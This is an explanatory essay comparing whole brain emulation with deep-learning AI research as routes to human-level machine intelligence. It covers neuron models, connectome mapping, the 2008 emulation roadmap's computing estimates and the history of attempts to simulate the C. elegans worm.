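# Whole brain emulation and AI research as routes to machine intelligence: how far each has come and which is likelier to arrive first

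## What the two routes are and how progress on them can be compared

Whole brain emulation and artificial intelligence (AI) research are two proposed routes to a machine as intelligent as a human. To emulate a brain, scientists measure it closely enough to write a computer program that reproduces its inner workings, and then run the program. AI researchers build systems that perform tasks that require intelligence, but whose inner workings don't have to resemble a brain's. Most of their recent progress has come from deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks.

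Emulation is a much smaller field than AI research. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. The report is the best guide to the field's terms, though some of its five authors have a stake in the subject. Philip Shiu built a model of the fruit fly's brain and holds equity in Eon Systems, which works on emulation, and Anton Arkhipov has led work to build mouse brain models at the Allen Institute in Seattle.

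### Neurons, synapses and recordings

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. When it receives enough signals from other neurons close together in time, it fires a spike, a pulse of voltage that lasts about a millisecond and travels down an output fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the spike releases chemicals that make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. The synaptic weight is the strength and sign of this effect. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection.

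The animals that matter most to brain emulation research range from the worm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, to humans, with about 86 billion. A zebrafish larva has about 100,000, an adult fruit fly about 140,000 and a mouse about 70 million.

A wiring map leaves out much of what a brain does. Synapses strengthen and weaken with experience (plasticity), and chemicals such as dopamine spread through the tissue and change how whole populations of neurons respond (neuromodulation). So Zanichelli and colleagues treat mapping as one of three capabilities that emulation requires, alongside recording a brain's activity and building a running model from both kinds of data.

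Recording neural activity requires a living animal, and every method limits either how many neurons researchers can follow or how precisely they can time the activity. In calcium imaging, researchers film neurons that carry a protein whose brightness rises with their activity. They can follow up to about a million mouse neurons this way, but usually at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes in many cells. Electrodes catch every spike to the millisecond but reach only hundreds or a few thousand neurons. With optogenetics, researchers can also add a light-sensitive protein to chosen neurons, switch them on or off with light, and watch how the rest of the network responds. This shows which neurons drive which, whereas filming alone shows only which ones tend to be active together.

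Modellers set the properties of their model neurons so that the model's activity fits some of the recordings, then test whether the model predicts the rest.

### From tissue to connectome

Mapping starts once the animal is dead. Technicians fix the brain, preserving its structure with chemicals, then cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one, normally with an electron microscope. According to Schons in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres wide and the thinnest nerve fibres are tens of nanometres across, so each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, of the image must measure about 10 to 20 nanometres a side.

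Software then aligns the images into a solid volume and traces the outline of each neuron from one section to the next. It can make a split error, which breaks one neuron into pieces so that a branch and its synapses are missing from the cell they belong to, or a merge error, which joins two neurons into one cell that does not exist. People find and correct these errors by hand, and this proofreading is the slowest part of the work. Schons's later essay, *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), gives a time of 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and branches more. At those rates, a fly brain takes roughly 30 working years and a mouse brain would take about 1.4 million. Nobody will pay for that much work, so mapping a mouse brain depends on software that does most of the proofreading.

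Electron microscope images show shapes but very little chemistry, so even a perfectly proofread connectome made from them has gaps. The images reveal hardly anything about which receptors sit at a synapse or which ion channels (the pores that carry a neuron's currents) line the neuron's membrane. These molecules help determine how strongly one cell affects another.

### A neuron as an equation

To run a connectome, modellers have to put something at each point of the map that behaves like a neuron. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest choices. It reduces the cell to a single changing number, the voltage V across its membrane, and one equation:

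τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + RI

Here, I is the current flowing in, R is the electrical resistance of the membrane, E is the voltage at which the cell rests, and τ is a time constant that sets how quickly charge leaks away. The term −(V − E) pulls the voltage back towards rest, and RI pushes it up. Under a separate rule, the neuron fires when V reaches a threshold, and V then drops back to a reset value.

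A neuron with round textbook values rests at −70 millivolts, fires at −50 and resets to −70. It has a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a resistance of 100 megaohms. With a steady current of 0.25 nanoamperes, RI (the current times the resistance) is 25 millivolts, so the voltage climbs towards −45, which is above the threshold. It reaches −60.2 after 10 milliseconds, −54.2 after 20 and −50 after about 32. The neuron then fires and resets, and repeats this about 31 times a second. At 0.15 nanoamperes the voltage levels off at −55 and the neuron never fires. Doubling the current from 0.25 to 0.5 nanoamperes roughly triples the rate, to about 98 spikes a second.

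In a network, the current comes from other neurons. Each incoming spike adds or subtracts a small jolt whose size is the synaptic weight. The connectome shows which neurons send jolts to which, and the number of synapses is a reasonable first guess at the weight. But with the numbers above, a modeller who set all the weights two thirds too high could have this neuron firing 31 times a second when the real one was silent. The microscope images don't show the resting voltage, the threshold or the time constant either, so modellers have to measure them, fit them to recordings or assume them.

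More detailed models drop some of these simplifications. A Hodgkin-Huxley model adds equations for the ion channels, which open and close as the voltage changes, so the spike arises from the equations instead of a separate rule. A multicompartment model divides the neuron into many segments, each with its own voltage and channels. A signal that enters far out on a branch then reaches the cell body later and weaker than one that enters close by, as in a real cell.

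This detail adds parameters, the adjustable numbers in the equations. Schons writes that a model of a single detailed neuron can easily have 50,000 of them, often more than the available data can determine, and that fitting can then produce several incompatible solutions. Adding detail therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the project's findings, lists experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

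### Simulation, emulation and a scale between them

Zanichelli and colleagues take their definition of emulation from a roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008 at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. A running model counts as an emulation if it matches a system's outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. A simulation, given the same inputs and starting conditions, also matches the outputs but does not necessarily reproduce their internal causes.

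Their example is a large language model (an AI system that learns to predict text) trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

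The example makes the distinction clear, but it describes a more complete emulation than anyone is likely to build soon. Researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many animals or people, so Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, with no particular individual's memories. A generic human emulation would therefore have no childhood memories to report.

Writers in the field also use "simulation" loosely. In *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) see no fundamental reason why a "computer simulation" of an individual human brain could not behave indistinguishably from the original. They clearly mean what the report calls an emulation. Schons himself called language models "brain simulation models" in his 2025 guide but denied that they were brain simulators in his 2026 essay.

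The phrase "at a chosen level of biophysical detail" in the definition lets a modeller call almost anything an emulation by choosing a coarse enough level. The report therefore grades models on seven dimensions and sets a floor, the "minimal brain emulation". The table shows the two ends of each dimension and the floor as given on the revised edition's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

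| Dimension | Low end | High end | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial connections | Complete, verified connectome | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses |
| Neurons covered | A small circuit | About the whole body | About all neurons in the brain |
| Cell types | One | Diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells | Diversity of cell types |
| Model neuron | Units that do not spike | Multicompartment neurons | At least point neurons, such as leaky integrate-and-fire |
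| Plasticity | None | Full, with connections growing and disappearing | No requirement stated |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | No requirement stated |
| Timing | No time, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds or faster | The timescale of spikes |

The minimum standard is strict about wiring and lenient about most other things. A model could pass even if it could never learn anything and dopamine had no effect in it. Passing also doesn't show that a model is accurate, which is measured separately. A second set of scales covers how complex the model's behaviour is and whether the model shows an individual's personality, copes with situations unlike those it was fitted to, and learns over seconds, days or years.

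Schons uses his own, stricter standard, the "biologically faithful" emulation. It requires multicompartment neurons, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells and a virtual body. No existing model comes close to meeting these requirements.

The 2025 report also applies the term "whole brain" only to models that include at least 90 percent of the neurons in the animal's brain. The revised edition raises this to 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. By the figures in Schons's guide, Shiu's fruit fly model contains a little over 127,000 of about 140,000 neurons, or 91 percent, so it meets the old threshold but not the new one.

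### How deep learning works

A deep neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the result through a fixed function to the next layer. Most networks don't simulate the voltages or spikes of biological neurons. Training starts from random weights. To train a language model, engineers have the network predict the next word of a text and compare the prediction with the word that follows. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and the program moves each weight a small step in that direction. If the network gave the right word a probability of 5 percent, the next time it will give that word a slightly higher probability. After enough text, the predictions become very good. For tasks that have a score but no single right answer, such as games,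 engineers adjust the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely.

None of this requires measuring a brain. Text, images and game scores are enough, and much of this data is already digital, whereas emulation depends on tissue data that, according to Schons, only a few thousand laboratories produce. A training program can also check a network's answers against the right ones millions of times a day, while a modeller who wants to know whether a simulated fly correctly predicts the activity of a neuron nobody has recorded must wait for an experiment on a real fly.

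### What to measure

Emulation researchers measure progress by how faithfully they reproduce an animal, while AI researchers measure it by the tasks a system completes. Emulation researchers hope to move to larger animals as they succeed. Neither measure is much use for the other route. A perfect emulation of *C. elegans* would crawl, feed and learn to associate a few smells, but it would score zero on a programming test. A language model that proves theorems ranks near the bottom on fidelity, and proving more theorems would not raise its rank.

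An AI system that can do half of a programmer's tasks is already useful, but nobody knows what an emulation of half a human brain would do, and it might do nothing coherent. Emulation's score on a task-based measure could therefore stay near zero for decades and rise steeply at the end, so a low score today is weak evidence about how far away a working human emulation is. Success with small animals is likewise only limited evidence that human emulation is close. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse, and Schons concedes that generalising from millimetre-sized animals to larger brains is speculative.

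A fair comparison has to use several separate measures. For emulation, the simplest is the share of an animal's neurons that researchers have mapped, recorded and modelled, and these three shares can differ greatly. In the fruit fly, researchers have mapped essentially the whole brain and modelled about 91 percent of it, but they have recorded only about 1 percent of its neurons simultaneously at single-cell resolution.

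Another measure is which behaviours a model reproduces. It matters whether the modellers built the behaviour in and whether anyone checked the result against live animals. Schons describes a demanding version, the "embodied" Turing test, which all current models fail. A model passes if observers cannot tell the movements of its virtual body from a recording of the real animal.

The comparable measure for AI is the tasks a system completes. This includes its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. As with brain models, independent measurements are stronger evidence than a developer's own.

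Cost can be measured on both routes, but money spent mapping neurons and money spent training AI models buy such different things that only the trends are worth comparing. The routes are also not fully separate, because the software that traces neurons is built with deep learning, and better AI makes connectomes cheaper to produce.

The remaining way to compare the routes is by the dates forecasters give for each one's arrival. These dates share a unit, but they depend on what counts as arrival. Someone who accepts the report's minimum could reasonably expect a fruit fly emulation to arrive years earlier than someone who requires Schons's full list would.

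## The early case for brain emulation, 1988 to 2011

In the two decades before deep learning took off in 2012, a well-informed person could reasonably expect brain emulation to arrive before human-level AI. AI researchers had no system with anything like a person's range of abilities, and they did not agree on what was missing. Emulation looked more like a very large engineering project. The main texts are *Mind Children* (1988), a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec; *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay by Robin Hanson; and *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom. Only Hanson argues that emulation may well come first, and his argument depends on AI being hard.

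### How much computing a brain does

In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) asks how far computers had to go to match a brain. He starts with the retina, the sheet of neurons at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each carrying roughly ten signals a second about spots, lines or movement in its patch of the image. Computer vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to produce the equivalent of one signal. A million fibres times ten signals a second times 100 instructions is a billion instructions a second, about the speed of the fastest commercial supercomputer of the day.

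The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. Moravec chose a multiplier of 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion (10¹³) instructions a second. Computing had been getting 1,000 times cheaper every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in about forty. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a later note, describes his switch to the volume ratio, which raises the estimate tenfold.

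This estimate is for AI rather than emulation, because the vision programs did the retina's job without copying its cells, and simulating the cells takes far more computing. Moravec also wrote about copying brains. In one scenario from *Mind Children*, which *Pattern Identity* recounts, a robot surgeon lays a hand covered in microscopic instruments on a patient's exposed brain and scans the top few millimetres. But in *The Age of Robots* he calls imitating nervous systems a very slow route to an intelligent machine, partly because examining a working brain in detail is so tedious. He preferred to build robots and add abilities one at a time, roughly as evolution had done with animals.

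### The argument for copying

After nine years in AI research, Hanson had come to suspect that designing an intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest design tasks. If so, computers as powerful as a brain would arrive well before anyone knew how to program them to think. In the meantime, neuroscientists might learn how small units of the brain, such as synapses or cells, respond to one another. They could then take a brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run the whole brain as software. Hanson calls the result an upload. He compares the process to porting a program to a new machine, which requires understanding the language the program is written in but not the program itself.

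Together with the roadmap, this gives an argument in four steps:

1. The human brain is a working example of human-level intelligence.
2. Copying it requires knowledge of its parts but no theory of intelligence.
3. Scanning, computing and neuroscience improve steadily.
4. Researchers can therefore estimate when emulation will arrive, and nobody can do the same for AI.

A digital computer might be unable to do what brains do. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that the brain depends on exotic quantum effects. Hanson found this extremely unlikely, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite a calculation by another physicist, Max Tegmark, that such quantum states would break down about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons normally operate, which makes Penrose's objection rather weak. A bigger problem for the case for emulation is that the brain's example supports AI just as much, because it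 shows that intelligent machinery is possible but not that copying the brain is the easier way to build it.

The claim that copying needs no theory depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. An emulator of an old computer reproduces its bits and ignores the currents in its wires, because the fine detail of the currents doesn't affect the bits. A turbulent fluid has no such cut-off, because small eddies keep changing large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no usable cut-off either. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's sensory decision. This is a problem for models of only the average activity of large groups of neurons, but it doesn't rule out a model that includes every cell.

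Even if there is a cut-off, researchers have to learn how the parts above it work, and in 2008 they still had much to learn. Neuroscientists knew of about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators. Sandberg and Bostrom expected them to find around 50 more signalling chemicals over the next twenty years or so. Their table of possible complications rates unknown transmitters as very likely to matter but only a "minor" problem to implement. Elsewhere, though, they call modelling neuromodulation quantitatively a sizeable challenge, which seems nearer the truth.

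Sandberg and Bostrom point out that if neuroscientists worked out the brain's learning rules, engineers might be able to use them in an AI system without copying anybody's brain. This is probably the best objection to the claim that emulation will arrive before AI, because it applies even if emulation research goes well.

Only computing had a long, well-measured trend of steady improvement, because companies kept paying for better chips. Microscopy and brain modelling depended mostly on research funding. Some tasks, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks or identifying every cell type and synapse automatically, had hardly any customers outside emulation, and Sandberg and Bostrom admit that these were the hardest to forecast. They also expected extra money to help less with gaps in neuroscience than with a shortage of microscopes or computers. Even so, they thought computing power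 and funding for large scanning facilities were most likely to hold emulation back. That judgement now looks wrong, since Zanichelli and colleagues' project names experimental data instead.

### AI at the time

By the late 1980s, according to Moravec, AI programs could play chess, prove geometry theorems and diagnose illnesses about as well as trained people. But they had no common sense, so a medical program given the symptoms of a faulty car was likely to prescribe an antibiotic. Artificial neural networks, the forerunners of deep learning, did best at the simple kinds of learning that slugs can do. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. When the roadmap came out in 2008, the best Go programs still played at amateur level, and no system could switch between kinds of problems as a person does.

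Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that AI, unlike emulation, had no clear measure of how far away success was. That was fair in 2008, but the lack of a measure was not evidence that AI was far away or that emulation would arrive first.

Moravec also thought he could measure AI progress by computing power. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the computers available to robotics researchers stayed at about a million instructions a second until around 1990. They reached 100 million by the middle of the decade, and robots began to succeed at previously impossible tasks, such as driving long distances fast. If AI progress follows computing power, the trends that Sandberg and Bostrom used to date emulation also give a rough date for AI. Moravec had suggested that robots would be ready for humanlike intellectual abilities by about 2030.

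In a 1998 exchange with Moravec, Hanson asked whether this meant that a research director could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Faster machines help only if somebody knows what to run on them, and in 1998 it was far from clear that anybody did. Many AI researchers were more hopeful than Hanson, who says in a footnote that they disagreed with him about how hard the problem was. The roadmap also lists AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation.

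### How much detail is enough

Any estimate of when emulation will arrive depends on how detailed the model has to be. The roadmap came from a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced a scale of levels that Sandberg and Bostrom adapted. Each level from 5 to 10 adds detail to the one before. The table gives their estimates for emulating a human brain in real time, with the earliest year in which they thought $1 million would buy enough processing power. They made one projection from ordinary commercial computers and another from supercomputers, which had been improving faster.

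| Level | What the model represents | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Modules of thought, as in classic AI | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2 | Connections between brain regions | 0.00003 | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
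| 4 | Spiking neurons and changing synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene expression | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Where the complexes sit inside the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
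| 10 | Individual molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants expected a level between 4 and 6 to suffice. Two were more optimistic, and two thought that the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9. Fiala thought that capturing an individual brain would take at least level 4, and that a full account of what neurons compute would probably take level 6 or deeper. The poll is weak evidence, but no experiment had settled the question.

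Even between levels 4 and 6, the estimated dates for sufficient processing power run from 2019 to 2087. Sandberg and Bostrom's rough conclusion was that full human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. That date could move by decades depending on how much of the brain's detail an emulation had to reproduce, which nobody knew.

Memory looked easier, and they expected $1 million to buy enough for levels 4 and 5 by 2019 and for level 6 by 2029. The microscope images would be harder to store. A complete set for one human brain would fill about a billion terabytes even when compressed, and that much storage would cost more than $1 million until 2043. A scanning team would probably have to trace neurons from the images as it went along and discard most of the originals.

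### The level 4 estimate, worked through

The roadmap rounds the human brain to 10¹¹ neurons. With about 10⁴ synapses each, that makes 10¹⁵ synapses. A level 4 model updates each synapse 1,000 times a second, or once per millisecond, and each update takes about 10 arithmetic operations:

10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ synapses × 10³ updates per second × 10 operations = 10¹⁹ operations per second

The memory estimate is based on 8 bytes per synapse, four for where the synapse connects and four for its current state, for a total of 8 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 8,000 terabytes.

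The roadmap's table gives 10¹⁸ operations per second, a tenth of what its own factors imply. The roadmap assumes that supercomputers become ten times faster every 3.7 years, so they would reach the corrected figure about four years later.

The price is a larger problem. The supercomputer dates are supposed to be for a $1 million machine, but they start from Roadrunner, a Los Alamos National Laboratory machine that cost about $100 million and reached 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008. At the same rate, the price would take about seven more years to fall a hundredfold. The two corrections together move the level 4 date from 2019 to about 2030.

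Roadrunner had already met the processing estimate for level 3 when the roadmap appeared. No supercomputer met the printed figure for level 4 until 2022, when Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. That was three years later than estimated, and Frontier's speed is only about a tenth of the corrected figure. Frontier cost about $600 million, so $1 million bought roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. This is enough for level 3, a year ahead of the estimate for ordinary computers, but less than 1/500 of even the printed figure for level 4. Level 5 would need about 9,000 Frontiers.

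Emulating a brain also takes much more than a large enough computer. The roadmap lists a 2005 simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that matched the human brain in size, with 10¹¹ simple spiking neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses. It ran on a cluster of only 27 processors and took nearly fifty days to compute one second of activity. The program generated the connections at random, so the network did not reproduce the wiring of any actual brain.

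### From worm to human

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed starting with small pieces of nervous system, such as a retina, and building a largely automated pipeline that turns a tissue sample into a running model. Once the pipeline worked, researchers would apply it to *C. elegans* or another animal whose nervous system has a fixed layout, then to an invertebrate that learns, such as a snail or an insect, then to a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and finally a human.

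Emulating each animal would test something new. Experimenters could train a snail before scanning it, for example, and check whether the emulation responded as the snail had learned to. Larger mammals would show how well memories, skills and individuality survive emulation, and would reveal safety concerns before anyone tried it on a person.

The gaps between the later animals looked short, at least for computing. A mouse has about 0.1 percent as many synapses as a human, so the hardware for a mouse emulation would arrive 11 years before the hardware for a human one on the supercomputer trend, and 19 years before it on the slower trend. For a macaque monkey, with 14 percent, the lead is only three to five years. If computing power were the last obstacle, people would see steadily more complex animal emulations and have time to prepare for a human one. But if neuroscience or image interpretation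 were the last obstacle, computers would already be powerful enough, and researchers could go from simple animals to complex ones quite suddenly.

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. The worm was the obvious candidate because its wiring had been mapped more than twenty years earlier. But its neurons are so small that researchers still lacked detailed measurements of their electrical behaviour, and Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that a snail or a fruit fly might be easier.

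## The wiring diagram of a worm and the attempts to run it, 1986 to 2021

*C. elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long. Sydney Brenner, a biologist at the Medical Research Council's laboratory in Cambridge, chose to study it in the 1960s because it was easy to breed and to study genetically, and its nervous system was small enough to describe completely. Most adults are hermaphrodites, which have 302 neurons arranged in almost the same way in every animal.

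The worm is a good test of whether researchers can copy a brain without a theory of how it works, because computers could handle a network of this size from the start. Its wiring diagram was published in 1986. By 2021, nobody had used it to build a model that behaved like a worm without choosing the values missing from the diagram to produce that behaviour.

### Making the map

John White joined Brenner in 1969 to trace the neurons by computer. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes a room-sized machine with 64 kilobytes of memory, for which the group had to write an operating system. The tracing program eventually ran, but never well enough, so White and a technician, Eileen Southgate, did the work by hand. They followed each neuron from one section of the worm to the next, marking it with a coloured number on large photographic prints. The project took 15 years from White's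 arrival.

For *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1986), White, Southgate and colleagues worked from about 8,000 prints of sections roughly 50 nanometres thick. They listed synapses as they traced each cell, so a synapse between two cells should have appeared twice, and they rechecked any that appeared only once. They counted about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, pores that let current pass directly between cells. Emmons reports that later researchers found one tracing error when they made neurons glow in living worms and compared them with the map.

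The map is a composite, because no single set of sections covered a whole animal. White and colleagues combined sections from several adult hermaphrodites, filled a gap in the rear half of the body with sections from a male, and used a larva to check the crowded region in the head. Where the sets overlapped, the animals were similar enough to match cell by cell. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the map cost about $5 million in 2025 money, or $16,500 per neuron.

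White and colleagues warned in the paper that the map was unlikely to match the working connections exactly. Some chemical signals act well beyond the synapse, and current can leak between fibres that run side by side.

### What the map could explain

A worm backs away from a touch on the head and crawls forward after a touch on the tail. The wiring diagram helped Martin Chalfie, then in Brenner's laboratory, explain why. The touch-sensitive cells in the head connect to the neurons for reversing, and those in the tail connect to the neurons for moving forward. Chalfie predicted which cells between the sensors and the muscles controlled each movement, and confirmed his predictions by killing those cells with a laser.

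Most other behaviour depends on the nerve ring, a dense bundle of fibres in the head. Emmons writes that the neurons there have so many cross-connections that a signal could get between almost any two of them in a few steps. With so many possible paths, it is hard to tell from the diagram which ones the worm uses.

Neuroscientists disagreed about how much this mattered. At a Columbia University debate covered in Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, Anthony Movshon said of the worm that "that connectome by itself has not explained anything". Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for more than two decades, answered that her group consulted the diagram for every experiment and that much of what biologists knew about the worm's rapid behaviours had come through it. Both can be right, because Bargmann used the diagram to choose experiments, whereas an emulation has to predict their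 results.

### The first models

In 2011 Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, looked for working models of the whole worm. His review, *Whole Brain Emulation: Looking At Progress On C. elegans*, lists three projects that had tried to build one, none of which had got very far. A history of the field on the website of OpenWorm, a later project, describes what became of them.

NemaSys, at the University of Oregon, began around 1997 and planned to model the worm's body, every neuron, every synapse and all the senses. It produced four papers on parts of the model. The Perfect *C. elegans* Project in Tokyo released an initial report in 1998 and nothing more.

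The Virtual *C. elegans* project at Hiroshima University got furthest, in about 2004 and 2005. Its simulated worm backed away from a poke on the head. But nobody had measured the synaptic weights, so the modellers found them with a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of weights, keeps those that give the most wormlike movement, alters them slightly and repeats. The model is a simulation in the sense used by Zanichelli and colleagues. Its worm reversed because the modellers had searched for weights that made it reverse, so its success is very little evidence that the weights resembled a real worm's.

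### OpenWorm

On 1 January 2010, Giovanni Idili, a software engineer, tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. A year later he started OpenWorm with Matteo Cantarelli and Stephen Larson, a doctoral student in San Diego. The project raised $121,000 from the public in 2014. By 2018 it had more than 90 contributors in 16 countries but no central source of funding.

*OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes software in layers. The bottom layer holds databases of the worm's anatomy and ion channels. A program called c302 uses them to model the nervous system, with neurons that range from integrate-and-fire to multicompartment, and calculates how strongly each muscle contracts. A second program, Sibernetic, represents the body and surrounding fluid as particles and calculates how the worm bends. The last layer compares the simulated movement with videos of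 real worms.

By 2018 the connectome in c302 could drive the simulated body, but Sarma and colleagues call the level of detail "inadequate for biological research". The modellers set the neurons' voltage dynamics by hand. Information also flowed only from the nervous system to the body, so the simulated worm could crawl but could not detect touch. The modellers had not yet simulated even the touch reflex that Chalfie had worked out in the 1980s, though they planned to.

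Larson had heard early on that this might happen. In the discussion below Kaufman's review, the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth passed on advice from David Hall, who had helped collect the connectome data. Hall thought that nobody should spend time simulating the worm from existing data, because so little was known about how its neurons and synapses worked. Larson replied that a model would show which measurements were missing, so that experimenters could make them. The project did find some of these gaps. For example, electrical recordings existed for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels, and the modellers had to borrow values from related channels in other species. But this was a modest result for seven years of work, and volunteers with laptops could not make the missing measurements.

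The project's best-known product was a Lego robot that Timothy Busbice, one of OpenWorm's founders, connected to a program based on the connectome in 2014. *open source* (2017), a blog post that reproduces press coverage of the robot, says that a sonar sensor replaced the worm's nose neurons. Science Alert reported that researchers had uploaded a worm.

Kaufman disagreed in his second review, *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014). As far as he could tell, Busbice had set every weight to +1 or −1, and it was unclear how Busbice had chosen the signs. Many different networks would make a robot turn away from a wall, so that behavior doesn't show that this network worked like a worm's.

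### Nemaload and its timetable

David Dalrymple, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), joined the same 2011 discussion with a different plan. He compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with every component erased and only the wires left. His project, Nemaload, was meant to identify the components. He planned to use optogenetics to switch individual neurons on and off in living worms, thousands of times, and record how the rest of the network responded. A statistical program would choose the next neuron to disturb based on the results so far.

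Dalrymple wrote, "I expect to be finished with C. elegans in 2-3 years." When a reader asked for probabilities, he put 76 percent on a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system by June 2014 and 99.8 percent on one by January 2020. He assigned 0.04 percentage points of the remaining 0.2 to a catastrophe that disrupted neuroscience and 0.16 to the problem being hard enough to take eight years.

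Readers objected at once, and one gave a 90 percent chance that no worm would be emulated by 2015. Dalrymple agreed that he was probably committing the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take, but he kept his numbers. Three projects had already failed, and Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, in that case gives a fourth attempt a one in five chance of success. Dalrymple had a better method than his predecessors and could reasonably give a higher estimate, but not 99.8 percent.

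Both predictions were wrong. According to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025), Dalrymple left Nemaload in 2012. The project ended in October 2013, according to OpenWorm's history.

### Keeping score

Kaufman's own forecast was at the other extreme. He concluded in 2011 that human emulation was probably hundreds of years away, and explained the figure in the comments. The worm had taken 25 years so far and might take ten more. A human might need 100 times as much discovery, and early success might attract enough people to make the work go ten times faster:

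(25 + 10) × 100 ÷ 10 = 350 years

The factor of 100 is the weak point. Kaufman defended it on the grounds that worms are transparent, thin and learn little, so methods that work on them may not carry over to people, but he agreed that this was not strong evidence. Another reader pointed out that most of the work in the Human Genome Project went into developing methods, and that the sequencing then went quickly. A third suspected that the hard part was understanding individual cells. If so, the first working worm emulation would arrive only shortly before emulations of much larger brains, and the long wait for it would be poor evidence of the gap between worm and human.

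In 2015 Larson told CNN that OpenWorm was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way towards where we need to get". That percentage is hard to interpret because nobody has defined what complete would mean, but Larson clearly did not think the project was nearly finished.

*Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, returned to both projects and found no working simulation. Over the same decade, Go programs had gone from amateur play to beating the best players in the world. The post originally ended by repeating Kaufman's pessimism, and was later corrected several times. One correction attributed Nemaload's end partly to lack of funding. Another, added within a week, pointed to replies from people in the field, including Dalrymple.

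Dalrymple reported serious recent progress in filming the whole nervous system at once, but he knew of no published work that combined this with controlled stimulation of single cells, which he considered necessary. He said he had been overconfident about how easy Nemaload would be, and even more overconfident that other people would continue it. He thought there had been very little work towards the goal from 2014 to 2017. The post's title therefore understated the progress in instruments, though it was fair about the lack of progress in models.

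### Why the wiring did not fix the behaviour

An electron microscope shows where a synapse is but not whether it excites or inhibits. If each of the worm's 302 neurons has the same effect on all its partners, there are 2³⁰², or about 8 × 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Biologists have since identified the main transmitter in many of these neurons, which rules out most of the combinations, but a transmitter's effect also depends on the receptors of the cell that receives it.

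The strengths were missing too, since the 1986 map gives only the number of synapses between two cells.

The worm's neurons also differ from those in most simple models. Zanichelli and colleagues note that few of them are thought to spike. Most seem to use graded signals, releasing more transmitter the more their voltage rises. An integrate-and-fire neuron is a poor match for such a cell, whatever its threshold.

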